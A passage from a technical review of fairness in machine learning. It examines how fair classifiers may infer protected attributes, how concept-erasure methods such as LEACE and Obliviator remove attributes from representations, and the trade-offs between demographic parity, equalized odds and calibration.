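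The model can also get a person's group wrong. Someone in the favoured group with *g* = 0.2 needs an *f* above 0.15. With *f* = 0.1, they are worse off than the person above who scored −0.2, like the short-haired women in the hiring example. Such errors were fairly rare in the face data, where 94% of the group head's outputs were within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

The two heads needn't remain visible. Each is a weighted sum of the same numbers, *f = w<sub>f</sub>·z + b<sub>f</sub>* and *g = w<sub>g</sub>·z + b<sub>g</sub>*, so

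*F = (w<sub>f</sub> + a₁w<sub>g</sub>)·z + (b<sub>f</sub> + a₁b<sub>g</sub> + a₂)*

The merged network has a single head with one set of weights. Its architecture is the same as an ordinary classifier's, so you can't tell from the architecture that it adjusts scores by sex.

It is also about as accurate as the alternatives. The table gives accuracy for the "attractive" label after each method cut the disparity between men and women by at least the stated amount:

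| Method | Disparity cut by half | Disparity cut by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs, using each person's recorded sex | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| Two-headed model, inferring sex from the photograph | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| Massaging | 79.9% | 76.7% |
| Fairness penalty | 80.2% | Not achieved |

The penalty reached the 80% cut for only one of the eight target labels, while the two-headed model reached it for all of them. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) has since turned the construction into a public toolkit and extended it to other fairness measures, including equal true-positive rates. Developers can now choose this kind of internal sorting deliberately.

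### Switching the inferred group

Lohaus and colleagues then asked whether the networks trained with a penalty behave like the two-headed model. For each network, they looked for values of *a₁* and *a₂* that would make the two-headed model copy its decisions. With "attractive" as the target, the copy agreed with the original about as often as two networks trained the same way from different random starts agreed with each other. Subtracting a constant and a multiple of *g* from the fair network's score also recovered the decisions of an ordinary network with no fairness training. The match was poorer in some other cases, including some of the fairest networks trained by massaging.

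With a good copy, the team could run a counterfactual test, replacing *g* for every person in the test set with the median value for the other group and counting how many decisions changed. For the fairest networks predicting "attractive", up to about 30% changed, compared with only about 7% when the network was retrained from a different random start. With massaging and a smaller network, replacing *g* changed up to 35% of decisions. One sex only gained favourable decisions from the replacement, and the other only lost them.

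The results for "smiling" were much weaker. The penalty had reduced the gap between men and women only from 15 percentage points to 10, and few decisions changed. That fits the theory, since a small correction needs only a small difference between the cutoffs, but it also means the 30% figure doesn't apply to all fair classifiers.

I think the test is good evidence of sorting by apparent sex, though the team switched *g* in the copy and not in the fair network itself, and two networks can reach the same decisions in different ways. The fair networks also separated men and women more sharply as the penalty increased, which is what we'd expect if they were using sex.

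The test also changes *g* but not *f*, although both come from the same photograph. Without fairness training, *f*'s scores already differed between men and women. If the person had been of the other sex, *f* would probably have changed too, and might have cancelled some of the change in *g*. The 30% is therefore the share of decisions that depend on the group term, which may be larger than the share that would change in a true matched-pair test.

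Lohaus and colleagues say the test also can't show that sex caused a particular person's rejection, because retraining alone changes about 7% of decisions. They can only say that some people probably got a different decision because of their sex. Those people are likely to be borderline cases. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) compares several fairness methods and finds that they mostly change decisions for people about whom the original model was least confident, but that different methods affect different people.

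It's also debatable whether two people with the same *f* deserve the same decision. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that their fair networks engage in disparate treatment, but they concede that equal scores needn't mean equal merit if the training labels were biased. In the admissions experiment, for example, a model trained on the altered labels would tend to score women too low, and a lower cutoff for women would partly correct that error.

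### When fairer outputs don't mean more encoding

The link between fairer outputs and stronger encoding is less consistent in language models. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) reports the same link that Lohaus and colleagues found, but for biases in language datasets rather than race or sex. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports that models that made fair mortgage decisions still encoded racial information that could reverse them.

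Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, got mixed results with models that predict people's occupations from short biographies. They scored how easily a probe could extract gender, with higher scores meaning easier extraction. Repeating examples until each occupation had as many women as men raised the score from the ordinary model's 4.1 to 8.5, while some measures of output bias improved slightly. Deleting names and gendered words lowered the score to 1.7. Discarding examples to balance the occupations reduced output bias the most, but did not significantly change the probe's score. It cut the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gender gap in true-positive rates from 0.76 to 0.32.

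A model that is less likely to recognise race can even be more biased. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares a language model before and after alignment, the training that makes a model's answers more acceptable to people. Alignment reduced openly biased answers, but in tests of implicit association, the share of cases in which the model paired "black" with negative words rose from 64% to 91%. The aligned model seems to have read an ambiguous "black" as a colour, so its training against racial bias didn't take effect. When the prompts included racial names, the figure was 39%.

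So the effect depends a lot on what the training rewards. When training penalizes the gap between groups, the network can close that gap in any way, including by using a separate cutoff for each group. Other methods train the representation to contain no information about the group. If these methods succeed, the last layer has no *g* to add, and Lohaus and colleagues don't expect their findings to apply. But they didn't test such methods, and they note that earlier layers might still separate the groups.

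## Can a protected attribute be erased from a model's representations?

Concept erasure means changing a model's representations so that probes can't predict a chosen attribute from them. Developers can do this during training or by editing the representations of a trained model. How well it works depends a lot on which probes have to fail.

### Word embeddings and adversaries

The idea of erasing a protected attribute became popular with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Embeddings learned from ordinary text pick up stereotypes, such as the one in the title of a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* To counter this, they used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a "gender direction", then subtracted each gender-neutral word's component along it.

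*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found that gender could still be recovered from word embeddings after debiasing. A word like "nurse" can lose its component along the gender direction and still remain close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", and a classifier can learn to recover gender from that pattern.

Adversarial removal tries to keep a protected attribute out of a model's representations during training. The developer trains an encoder, which computes the representation, alongside an adversary, which learns to predict the attribute from that representation. The encoder learns to do its main task while increasing the adversary's errors. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the attribute seems to be gone.

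But the encoder only has to defeat one adversary, at that adversary's current stage of training. It can do this by moving the information into a form that the adversary hasn't been trained to detect. A new probe is trained after the encoder is frozen, so the representations stay fixed and training can run for as long as needed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg as showing that new classifiers can recover an attribute after adversarial training.

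A probe can fail to find information that a model's representations still contain. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained an encoder to remove gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, using a statistical penalty instead of an adversary. Small neural networks then predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw very intricate boundaries, was right about 80% of the time. When the team compressed the representations into fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, which shows that the information was still there after the erasure and the networks had failed to learn it.

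### Deleting directions one at a time

To test whether BERT uses parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, a method of repeated probing and deleting that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) repeated that experiment in *LEACE* and found that 20 rounds removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet a new linear probe still did better than always guessing the most common label.

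One reason is that a probe usually relies on a different direction from the one that separates the group averages. Suppose a representation has two numbers, *x₁* and *x₂*, each with variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Groups A and B are equally large and equally spread out. Their averages differ only in *x₁*, where A averages 1 and B averages −1. But *x₂* helps a probe correct for variation in *x₁* that is unrelated to group, so the best linear probe uses 2*x₁* − *x₂*. If we delete that direction, the group averages still differ by (0.4, 0.8). A second probe can use this difference, and deleting its direction too removes the entire representation.

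### Equal averages

A representation has *linear guardedness* if no linear probe can predict the attribute from it better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds if and only if every group has the same average representation, so a linear eraser has to remove the differences between those averages.

Suppose every group has the same average representation. A linear probe's average prediction is then the same for every group, because it equals the probe's prediction at the group's average representation. Probes normally learn by minimising a convex loss, and for such a loss, the probe's average loss over a group is at least the loss from giving everyone in the group the average prediction. Since that prediction is the same for all groups, giving it to everyone does at least as well as using the probe.

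If the groups' averages differ, a probe can do better than the best constant guess. Tilting the probe from that guess so that it scores one group's average higher reduces the standard log loss, as long as the tilt is small enough and in the right direction.

An equivalent condition is that every number in the representation has zero covariance with group membership. An eraser therefore has to delete the differences between group averages, and with two groups that is a single direction. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this with one formula and no training loop:

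*r(x) = x − M⁻¹QM(x − μ)*

Here *x* is a person's representation and *μ* is the overall average. The formula works as follows:

1. Subtract *μ* and multiply by *M*, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces *M⁻¹*.)
2. Apply *Q*, which keeps only the part that lies along the differences between group averages.
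3. Undo the rescaling with *M⁻¹* and subtract the result from *x*.

For two groups, this simplifies to

*r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]*

where *d* is the difference between the group averages and *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the whole population. LEACE slides each person along the line that joins the two averages, by an amount that depends on how strongly a linear probe would associate them with one group.

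In the two-number example, *d* is (2, 0) and LEACE turns (*x₁*, *x₂*) into (*x₂*/2, *x₂*), so both groups now average (0, 0). The new first number, *x₂*/2, is the best linear estimate of *x₁* from *x₂*. Setting *x₁* to zero would also have equalised the averages, but it would have changed the representations more, with an average squared distance of 2 instead of 1.5.

LEACE makes the "least change" in the sense that, among all linear edits (including shifts by a constant) that achieve linear guardedness, it has the smallest average squared distance between the old and new representations. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds even if the distance measure gives some directions more weight than others. However, a small change can still hurt performance on a particular task, because LEACE may delete a direction that the task depends on. A variant called SPLINCE tries to prevent this by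 also preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label.

Applying LEACE to BERT's representations of biographies left linear probes no better than chance at predicting gender. The accuracy of a classifier that predicts professions from the same representations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasure also narrowed the classifier's accuracy gap between men and women but didn't close it.

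LEACE also revises an earlier finding about how BERT uses parts of speech. It removed only 17 dimensions and damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 11, whereas nullspace projection damaged them most at layer 6. Some of the damage that Elazar and colleagues measured with nullspace projection may therefore have come from losing unrelated information.

Later layers can rebuild what an eraser removes from an earlier one, so Belrose and colleagues also edited every layer. They fitted LEACE to each layer in turn, after editing the layers before it. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B, a language model, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. A cruder linear eraser raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from their frequencies alone. An experimenter who used only the cruder method would have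 greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

### What equal averages leave behind

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose group A is split evenly between the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would leave this representation unchanged. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B, so any probe that can learn to multiply will identify everyone's group.

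The guarantee doesn't even cover every linear rule. In this example, a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing about the group, and every weighted sum of the two numbers has an AUC of 0.5. But the rule "guess A if the sum is above 1, and B otherwise" is right for three of the four points. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only convex losses, and the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. A firm that interviewed everyone whose sum was above 1 would interview half of A and nobody from B, even though the groups' average scores are equal.

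Real representations have the same problem, as Kim and colleagues' neural-network probes for sex and race showed. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of labels from the CelebA photographs, treating one label in each pair as sensitive. Their average results differed enormously between probes:

| Probe for the erased label | AUC |
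|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the images used to fit LEACE | 0.50 |
| Linear, tested on new images | 0.54–0.55 |
| Small neural network, tested on new images | 0.86–0.90 |

The theorem guarantees the 0.50, so an audit that checks only that figure will always pass. The guarantee doesn't cover people outside the sample, because LEACE estimates the group averages from that sample.

### Matching whole distributions

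To defeat every probe, an eraser has to make the entire distribution of representations the same for every group. Belrose and colleagues doubt that this is possible in general without destroying useful information. They point out that a representation could in principle contain an attribute in encrypted form, which no practical method could find or remove. Trained networks probably don't encrypt race, but the possibility makes a general guarantee hard to get.

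*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that searches for a smaller set of dimensions in which the groups are indistinguishable. It compares the groups by scoring the similarity between pairs of representations. The score is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 with distance. If representations are on average more similar within groups than between them, the groups' distributions differ.

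We can try this on the four points, with similarity equal to *exp(−distance²/4)*. The average similarity is 0.57 within each group and 0.37 between groups, so the method detects a difference that LEACE can't. Keeping only the first number of each point removes this difference, because half of each group is then at 1 and half is at −1, but it also discards half of the representation.

On real data, LEOPARD works best after LEACE has removed the linear signal. Users choose how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer hides the attribute better but also removes more of the other information.

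Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, can reshape the representation as well as delete directions from it. It trains a small network to make its output less dependent on the attribute, using a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the output and the attribute are independent. The network is also trained to keep its output dependent on the original representation and, when available, the task labels. Obliviator then rearranges the output to make the useful information more prominent, and repeats both steps many times.

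The team tested Obliviator with ten nonlinear probes and reported the accuracy of the most successful one. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance, while on representations that the team had fine-tuned for the task, the best competing method left it 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. The last few points took by far the longest to remove. On fine-tuned BERT representations of biographies, erasure without task labels took about 73 minutes, 70 of which were spent reducing the accuracy of gender prediction from 63% to chance.

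Simai and colleagues take a simpler approach. Their encoder turns a representation *x* into an erased version *z*, and a decoder rebuilds *x* from *z* and the person's group. Since the decoder receives the group separately, *z* doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on dependence between *z* and the group. The decoder can also take the other group as input and produce a version of the person with only the group changed, which could be useful for the swap tests described earlier.

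They prove that if rebuilding is perfect and *z* is fully independent of the group, then *z* keeps everything except the group, and no probe can recover the group from *z*. But the proof assumes that everything else about a person is independent of their group, and gender and profession rarely are independent. Training also isn't guaranteed to achieve perfect rebuilding and full independence, so in practice the evidence for this method, as for Obliviator, is that particular probes fail.

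The table compares these methods on BERT's representations of biographies. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear erasers, and chance is about 54% for gender.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99% | 80% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 59% | 56% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56% | 51% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54% | 54% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
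| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 56% | 66% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder and decoder | 56% | 74% | Simai and colleagues |

The two teams used different probes, so small differences between their results don't mean much. Still, hiding gender from nonlinear probes now lowers profession accuracy by perhaps 6 points, down from about 25. The loss also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator reduced accuracy only slightly on representations from DeepSeek, a larger language model, when it used profession labels.

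Some of the loss from erasing an attribute is unavoidable if the attribute is associated with the task. Akbari and colleagues show this with tweets labelled by sentiment and by race, with race guessed from dialect. They varied the share of happy tweets in African American English, used the opposite share for sad tweets, and erased race until probes could predict it only 55% of the time.

| Happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
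|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 76% | 70% |
| 70% | 74% | 63% |
| 80% | 72% | 58% |

In the 80% split, a tweet's sentiment correctly predicts its race label 80% of the time. If a classifier predicts sentiment with accuracy *a*, and its mistakes are equally common for both dialects, its output predicts race with accuracy 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*). To keep this at 55%, *a* can't be more than about 58%, which matches the team's result. The same calculation gives a limit of about 63% for the 70% split. So most of the accuracy loss in these two cases seems to come from the association between sentiment and race, not from flaws in the erasure method.

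*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) also equalises the groups' averages, but for curved functions of the representation. In the four-point example, one useful function would be the product of the two numbers, which averages 1 in A and −1 in B. KINDER computes many random wave-shaped functions, finds the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and deletes them. It can also equalise other statistics, such as variances. Its general guarantee covers only the statistics that the user selects. Guaranteeing full independence requires further assumptions, such as that those statistics are rich enough to reveal any remaining difference between the groups.

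KINDER's main results concern accuracy and fairness gaps more than whether new probes can still recover the protected attribute, so they are weaker evidence of erasure. But they show that some of the accuracy loss comes from the classifier that reads the edited representation. On a hospital-records task, accuracy was 92% without erasure and also 92% when the team trained the classifier together with the erasure step. It fell to 81% when they replaced that classifier with a linear probe.

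### Leaks among people with the same outcome

All of these methods are designed to hide the attribute across the whole population. He et al. show that the attribute can still leak among people with the same outcome, and that linear erasure sometimes makes this leak inevitable.

Suppose 80% of group A's applicants are qualified for a job and 40% of group B's are. The model's representation holds *q*, which is 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for the rest, and *g*, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. The group averages are (0.8, 0) and (0.4, 1). LEACE deletes the direction between them, and the only information left is the value of *q* + 0.4*g*:

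| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 1 | 1.4 |
| Unqualified | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The averages are equal, as the theorem requires. Ranking all the applicants by this number barely separates the groups (AUC 0.52), but among qualified applicants, the number reveals everyone's group. The eraser in effect adds 0.4 for everyone in B, much like the fair networks that added points for an inferred group.

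A proof by He and colleagues shows that this problem isn't specific to LEACE. If the outcome and the attribute are associated, a representation that keeps a linear signal about the outcome can't hide the attribute from linear probes both in the whole population and within each outcome group. SPLINCE is designed to keep the outcome signal, so it must also leak the attribute within outcome groups.

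Perfect nonlinear erasure has the same problem. If a representation is independent of the attribute but still carries information about an outcome associated with that attribute, anyone who knows the outcome can learn something more about the attribute from the representation. Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for the same reason when applied to decisions.

The team proposes erasing only the group differences among people with the same outcome. In the example, this deletes *g* and keeps *q*. The groups' averages then differ, but only because their qualification rates do. Anyone looking at the representation can still guess that a qualified applicant is more likely to be from A, but they could guess that from the qualification alone.

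He and colleagues tested this variant, TC-LEACE, on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without.

| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
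| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that the linear classifier had lost under LEACE, and it leaked no more than LEACE did. But nonlinear probes could still detect the tube after either method. TC-LEACE made little difference on average for the CelebA labels, most of which are only weakly associated with each other.

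An ordinary audit would have missed the leak in the X-rays. After LEACE, the best probe that wasn't given the diagnosis detected tubes with an AUC of 0.80. The diagnosis alone predicts tubes with an AUC of 0.89, so the representation appeared to add nothing to what the diagnosis already reveals.

Erasure can even add information about the attribute. Some researchers try to erase an attribute by subtracting each group's average from its members' representations. Suppose the applicants are the same as before, but their representations contain only the qualification *q*. After the subtraction, qualified applicants score 0.2 if they are from A and 0.6 if they are from B, so the representation now reveals every applicant's group. When He and colleagues applied this kind of subtraction to the X-rays, neural networks became better at detecting chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis,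 raising AUC by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with no erasure.

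## Does removing the attribute make decisions fairer?

Perfect removal would guarantee one kind of fairness. Suppose the representation *Z* has the same distribution in groups A and B, and the rest of the model receives nothing but *Z*. Any yes-or-no rule then amounts to accepting everyone whose representation falls in some set *S*, so

*P(accepted | A) = P(Z in S | A) = P(Z in S | B) = P(accepted | B)*

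The middle step holds because the distributions match. The result is demographic parity, which holds for every possible decision based on *Z* because the proof works for any *S*.

Removing a protected attribute from data can also constrain people who want to discriminate. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019) argues that this is the main purpose of removal. In its example, a credit bureau removes information about group membership from its data before a bank uses them. The bank may not care about fairness, or may even be hostile to one group, but if it has no other information about its applicants, it can't lend to the two groups at different rates. The bureau doesn't need to know what the bank plans to predict. An audit of outputs can't offer this protection, because it covers only decisions that a model has already made.

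Cleaning the data also restricts honest users. A bank with the original data could use any rule that the cleaned data allow, plus many others, so its best trade-off between accuracy and fairness is at least as good as it would be with the cleaned data. McNamara and colleagues call the difference between these two trade-offs the "cost of mistrust".

### The minimum number of errors

As the bank example showed, demographic parity forces errors when base rates differ. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have a disease, and a model flags the same share of each group. These are the fewest errors it can make:

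| Share flagged in each group | Sick men missed, per 100 men | Healthy women flagged, per 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 0 | 20 |

The total is never below 20. In general, if a model flags a share *s* of a group with base rate *π*, its error rate in that group is at least *|π − s|*. Parity makes *s* the same for both groups, so

*e<sub>A</sub> + e<sub>B</sub> ≥ |π<sub>A</sub> − s| + |π<sub>B</sub> − s| ≥ |π<sub>A</sub> − π<sub>B</sub>|*

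Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this bound and point out that at least one group must have an error rate of half the gap or more. The overall error rate can hide this. If women are a tenth of the patients and the model flags 30% of everyone, the overall error rate could be 2% even though 20% of women get a false alarm.

The bound applies to any method of reaching parity, including separate cutoffs. It loosens when parity is approximate. If the shares flagged differ by 5 points, for example, the errors must add up to at least 15 points. An "error" here, as in Lipton and colleagues' proof, is a disagreement with the recorded outcome, which may itself be wrong.

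### Matching groups within each outcome

A developer can instead make the groups' representations match among sick people, and separately among healthy people. Parikh and colleagues contrast this within-class matching with overall matching. The proof above then applies within each class, so the groups have equal true-positive rates among sick people and equal false-positive rates among healthy people. Within-class matching therefore guarantees equalized odds.

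If base rates differ, and the scores are informative but imperfect, each kind of matching rules out other criteria:

| | Overall matching | Within-class matching |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
| Rules out | Equalized odds, calibration by group | Demographic parity, calibration by group |

To see why within-class matching rules out calibration, suppose 60% of sick people and 20% of healthy people get a "high" score, whatever their sex. With the disease rates above, 18 of every 100 men are sick and score high, and 14 are healthy and score high, so a high score means a 56% chance of disease for men. For women the figures are 6 and 18, so the same score means a 25% chance.

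Within-class matching also offers narrower protection, because its guarantee covers only the outcome the developer used for matching. It wouldn't help a credit bureau that doesn't know what the bank will predict.

### What happened in the experiments

Parikh and colleagues tried both kinds of matching on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To widen the gaps in base rates, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. In the Adult census data, where the task is to predict who earns over $50,000, about 6% of the remaining women and 31% of the men were high earners. The table shows their averages for three of the seven tasks, with sex as the protected attribute. The Dutch census task is to predict who has a high-level occupation, and the edema task is to detect fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays.

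| Task and training | Task AUC | Probe AUC for sex | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult, overall matching | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, within-class matching | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census, overall matching | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
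| Dutch census, within-class matching | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Edema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Edema, overall matching | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Edema, within-class matching | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On Adult, overall matching nearly closed the gap in acceptance rates, but it made the model much less accurate and widened the gap in error rates from 28 points to 40. The matched model's scores averaged 12 points too high for women and 11 points too low for men. The Dutch census result is more striking because the ordinary model was close to equalized odds before any intervention.

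The evidence that within-class matching does much better is weaker than the table suggests. A run-by-run listing in the same paper, for the same version of the Adult data, shows equalized odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 for within-class matching, worse than ordinary training. Task AUC is also lower in the listing, so these runs may have used different model settings. If so, the benefit depends heavily on those settings.

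The results also depend on the cutoff. The team picked cutoffs that balance the two kinds of error, which were about 0.2 for Adult. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 reduces the equalized odds gap for overall matching from 0.40 to 0.06, mostly because the model then predicts a high income for very few people of either sex.

The X-ray results don't fit the claim that removal creates new bias. Overall matching halved the equalized odds gap for edema and reduced the gap in three of the seven tasks. A gentler version reduced the edema gap further, to 0.02. One likely reason is that the ordinary model exaggerated a real difference. It flagged men 15 points more often than women, while edema was only about 10 points more common in men. Pulling the groups together would first correct the exaggeration and then overcorrect. This supports Parikh and colleagues' advice to reduce only excess encoding.

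A developer who wants parity in one decision doesn't have to remove the attribute from the whole representation. On the Dutch data, matching only the final scores across groups gave the same parity as matching the representations, with a higher AUC (0.81 versus 0.71).

### Fairer decisions without removal

Many earlier studies reported that removing demographic information made models fairer. Parikh and colleagues suspect that some of those methods never removed the information. They first tried adversarial training on the X-rays at eight strengths, with five runs at each. In their reported results for edema, a probe could still identify sex with an AUC of about 0.95, even though the equalized odds gap was only 3 points. Someone who judged removal by that gap would have wrongly concluded that the training had removed information about sex.

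They also ran a smaller exploratory study of 51 configurations on the edema task, with one training run each. LEACE left sex detectable with an AUC of 0.96. Obliviator hid sex but lowered the AUC for edema from 0.84 to about 0.75. Penalties on statistical dependence succeeded in only 2 of 10 configurations, both of which reduced the representation to two numbers. A model that gave every patient the same output passed easily, although it could not distinguish patients with edema from those without it.

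Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (*10 Years of Fair Representations*, 2024) found the same problem on a much larger scale. They trained about 225,000 models on six datasets, using eight removal methods, and then had software search for the classifier that could best recover the attribute. Methods that add random noise to the representation or round it coarsely removed the attribute when the developer gave removal enough weight. The other methods often left it recoverable, even when the decisions looked fair.

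There is also a theoretical reason why the attribute may remain recoverable. If a network never gives two different inputs the same representation, it loses no information about the inputs, including the attribute. The theorem behind this argument assumes infinite precision and certain kinds of layer, so it may not apply to real networks. Even where it does apply, it shows only that the attribute is recoverable in principle, and a practical probe may still fail to recover it.

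Decisions can look fair even when the model still encodes the attribute. Cerrato and colleagues point out that when the attribute and the outcome are correlated, a weak classifier tends to treat groups alike because it predicts the outcome badly.

### Hiding the attribute and closing the gap

If encoding caused unfairness, the methods that hide an attribute best should also produce the fairest decisions. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested this on tweets labelled by sentiment and dialect and on biographies labelled by profession and gender, the same kinds of data used in the erasure experiments. They measured how well a neural network could recover the attribute and how much true-positive rates differed between groups. The table shows six of their eight methods.

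| Method | Leakage, tweets | Gap in points, tweets | Leakage, biographies | Gap in points, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88 | 38.8 | 98 | 14.9 |
| Nullspace projection | 87 | 14.4 | 98 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 79 | 9.6 | 89 | 9.4 |
| Mixing the groups' representations | 54 | 11.9 | 76 | 15.7 |
| Resampling the training data | 88 | 9.4 | 98 | 10.5 |
| Giving the model the attribute | 100 | 9.9 | 100 | 9.6 |

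A leakage of 100 means the network always recovers the attribute. The model that was given the attribute and trained on balanced data was among the fairest on both tasks. Mixing the groups' representations hid the attribute best, but on the biographies the gap was slightly wider than with no correction.

Shen and colleagues report correlations of 0.07 and −0.22 between hiding the attribute and treating groups equally. These figures deserve less weight than the table because the team calculated them from simulated points scattered around the results of five families of methods, which leaves very few independent observations. The table shows that a model can be fair without hiding the attribute, and can hide it reasonably well without becoming fairer. It doesn't show that removal never helps, since mixing the groups cut the gap on the tweets by more than two-thirds.

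### Erasing age from chest X-rays

Askari and Golnari give the clearest medical example of erasure helping. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from two models' (BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO) frozen representations of CheXpert images, then trained new classifiers on the result. They compared each age group's underdiagnosis rate, the share of sick patients a classifier labels healthy, with that of the largest age group.

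| Underdiagnosis gap | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 points | 5.4 points | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 points | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 5.1 points |

After erasure, the gap for patients under 40 shrank in all three training runs with BiomedCLIP, while AUC fell by about 0.02. But BiomedCLIP went from underdiagnosing patients over 80 less often than the largest group, by 2.7 points, to underdiagnosing them more often, by 3.5 points. The gap between Black and White patients roughly halved with BiomedCLIP, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. With RAD-DINO, that gap barely changed.

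Disease is rarer in young people, so a classifier that can detect a patient's age may require stronger signs of disease before flagging it in a young patient. Erasing age would weaken that tendency. However, we can't tell from the smaller gap how much young patients gained, because a gap can also shrink when a classifier gets worse for everyone else. The erasure was also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still identify sex from the RAD-DINO representations with an AUC of 0.99.

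Some people might want to remove demographic information to protect privacy. Askari and Golnari tested one privacy risk, that an attacker could work out whether a particular patient's records were in the training data. Erasure didn't reduce this risk. With a small neural network as the classifier, the attacker's AUC went from 0.698 to 0.700 on BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 on RAD-DINO. Using a simpler, linear classifier on RAD-DINO reduced the attacker's AUC to 0.694 without losing diagnostic accuracy.

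### When the attribute is medically relevant

An attribute is medically relevant if it changes a patient's chance of disease, or the best treatment, after taking into account the model's other inputs. In the earlier example, a high score meant a 56% chance of disease for a man and 25% for a woman. With equal numbers of men and women, a model that didn't use sex would estimate 43% for both. If doctors treat patients whose estimated risk is above 50%, these men go untreated. If they treat above 40%, these women get treatment that most of them don't need.

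Overall matching can do more damage than ignoring sex. Parikh and colleagues use breast cancer, which is very rare in men, as their extreme case. A model can still detect a tumour without data on the patient's sex. But a tumour is strong evidence that the patient is a woman, so a representation that contains no information about sex can't clearly indicate tumours either. The resulting model would have to flag as many men as women.

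Within-class matching would leave the tumour visible, but it can hide differences among people who have the disease. Suppose half of sick men have a severe form, compared with a fifth of sick women. If sick men are matched to sick women, any prediction of severity must put the same share of each group in the severe category. By the earlier bound, the two groups' error rates for severity must then add up to at least 30 percentage points. Some women with mild disease will look severely ill, or some severely ill men will look mildly ill.

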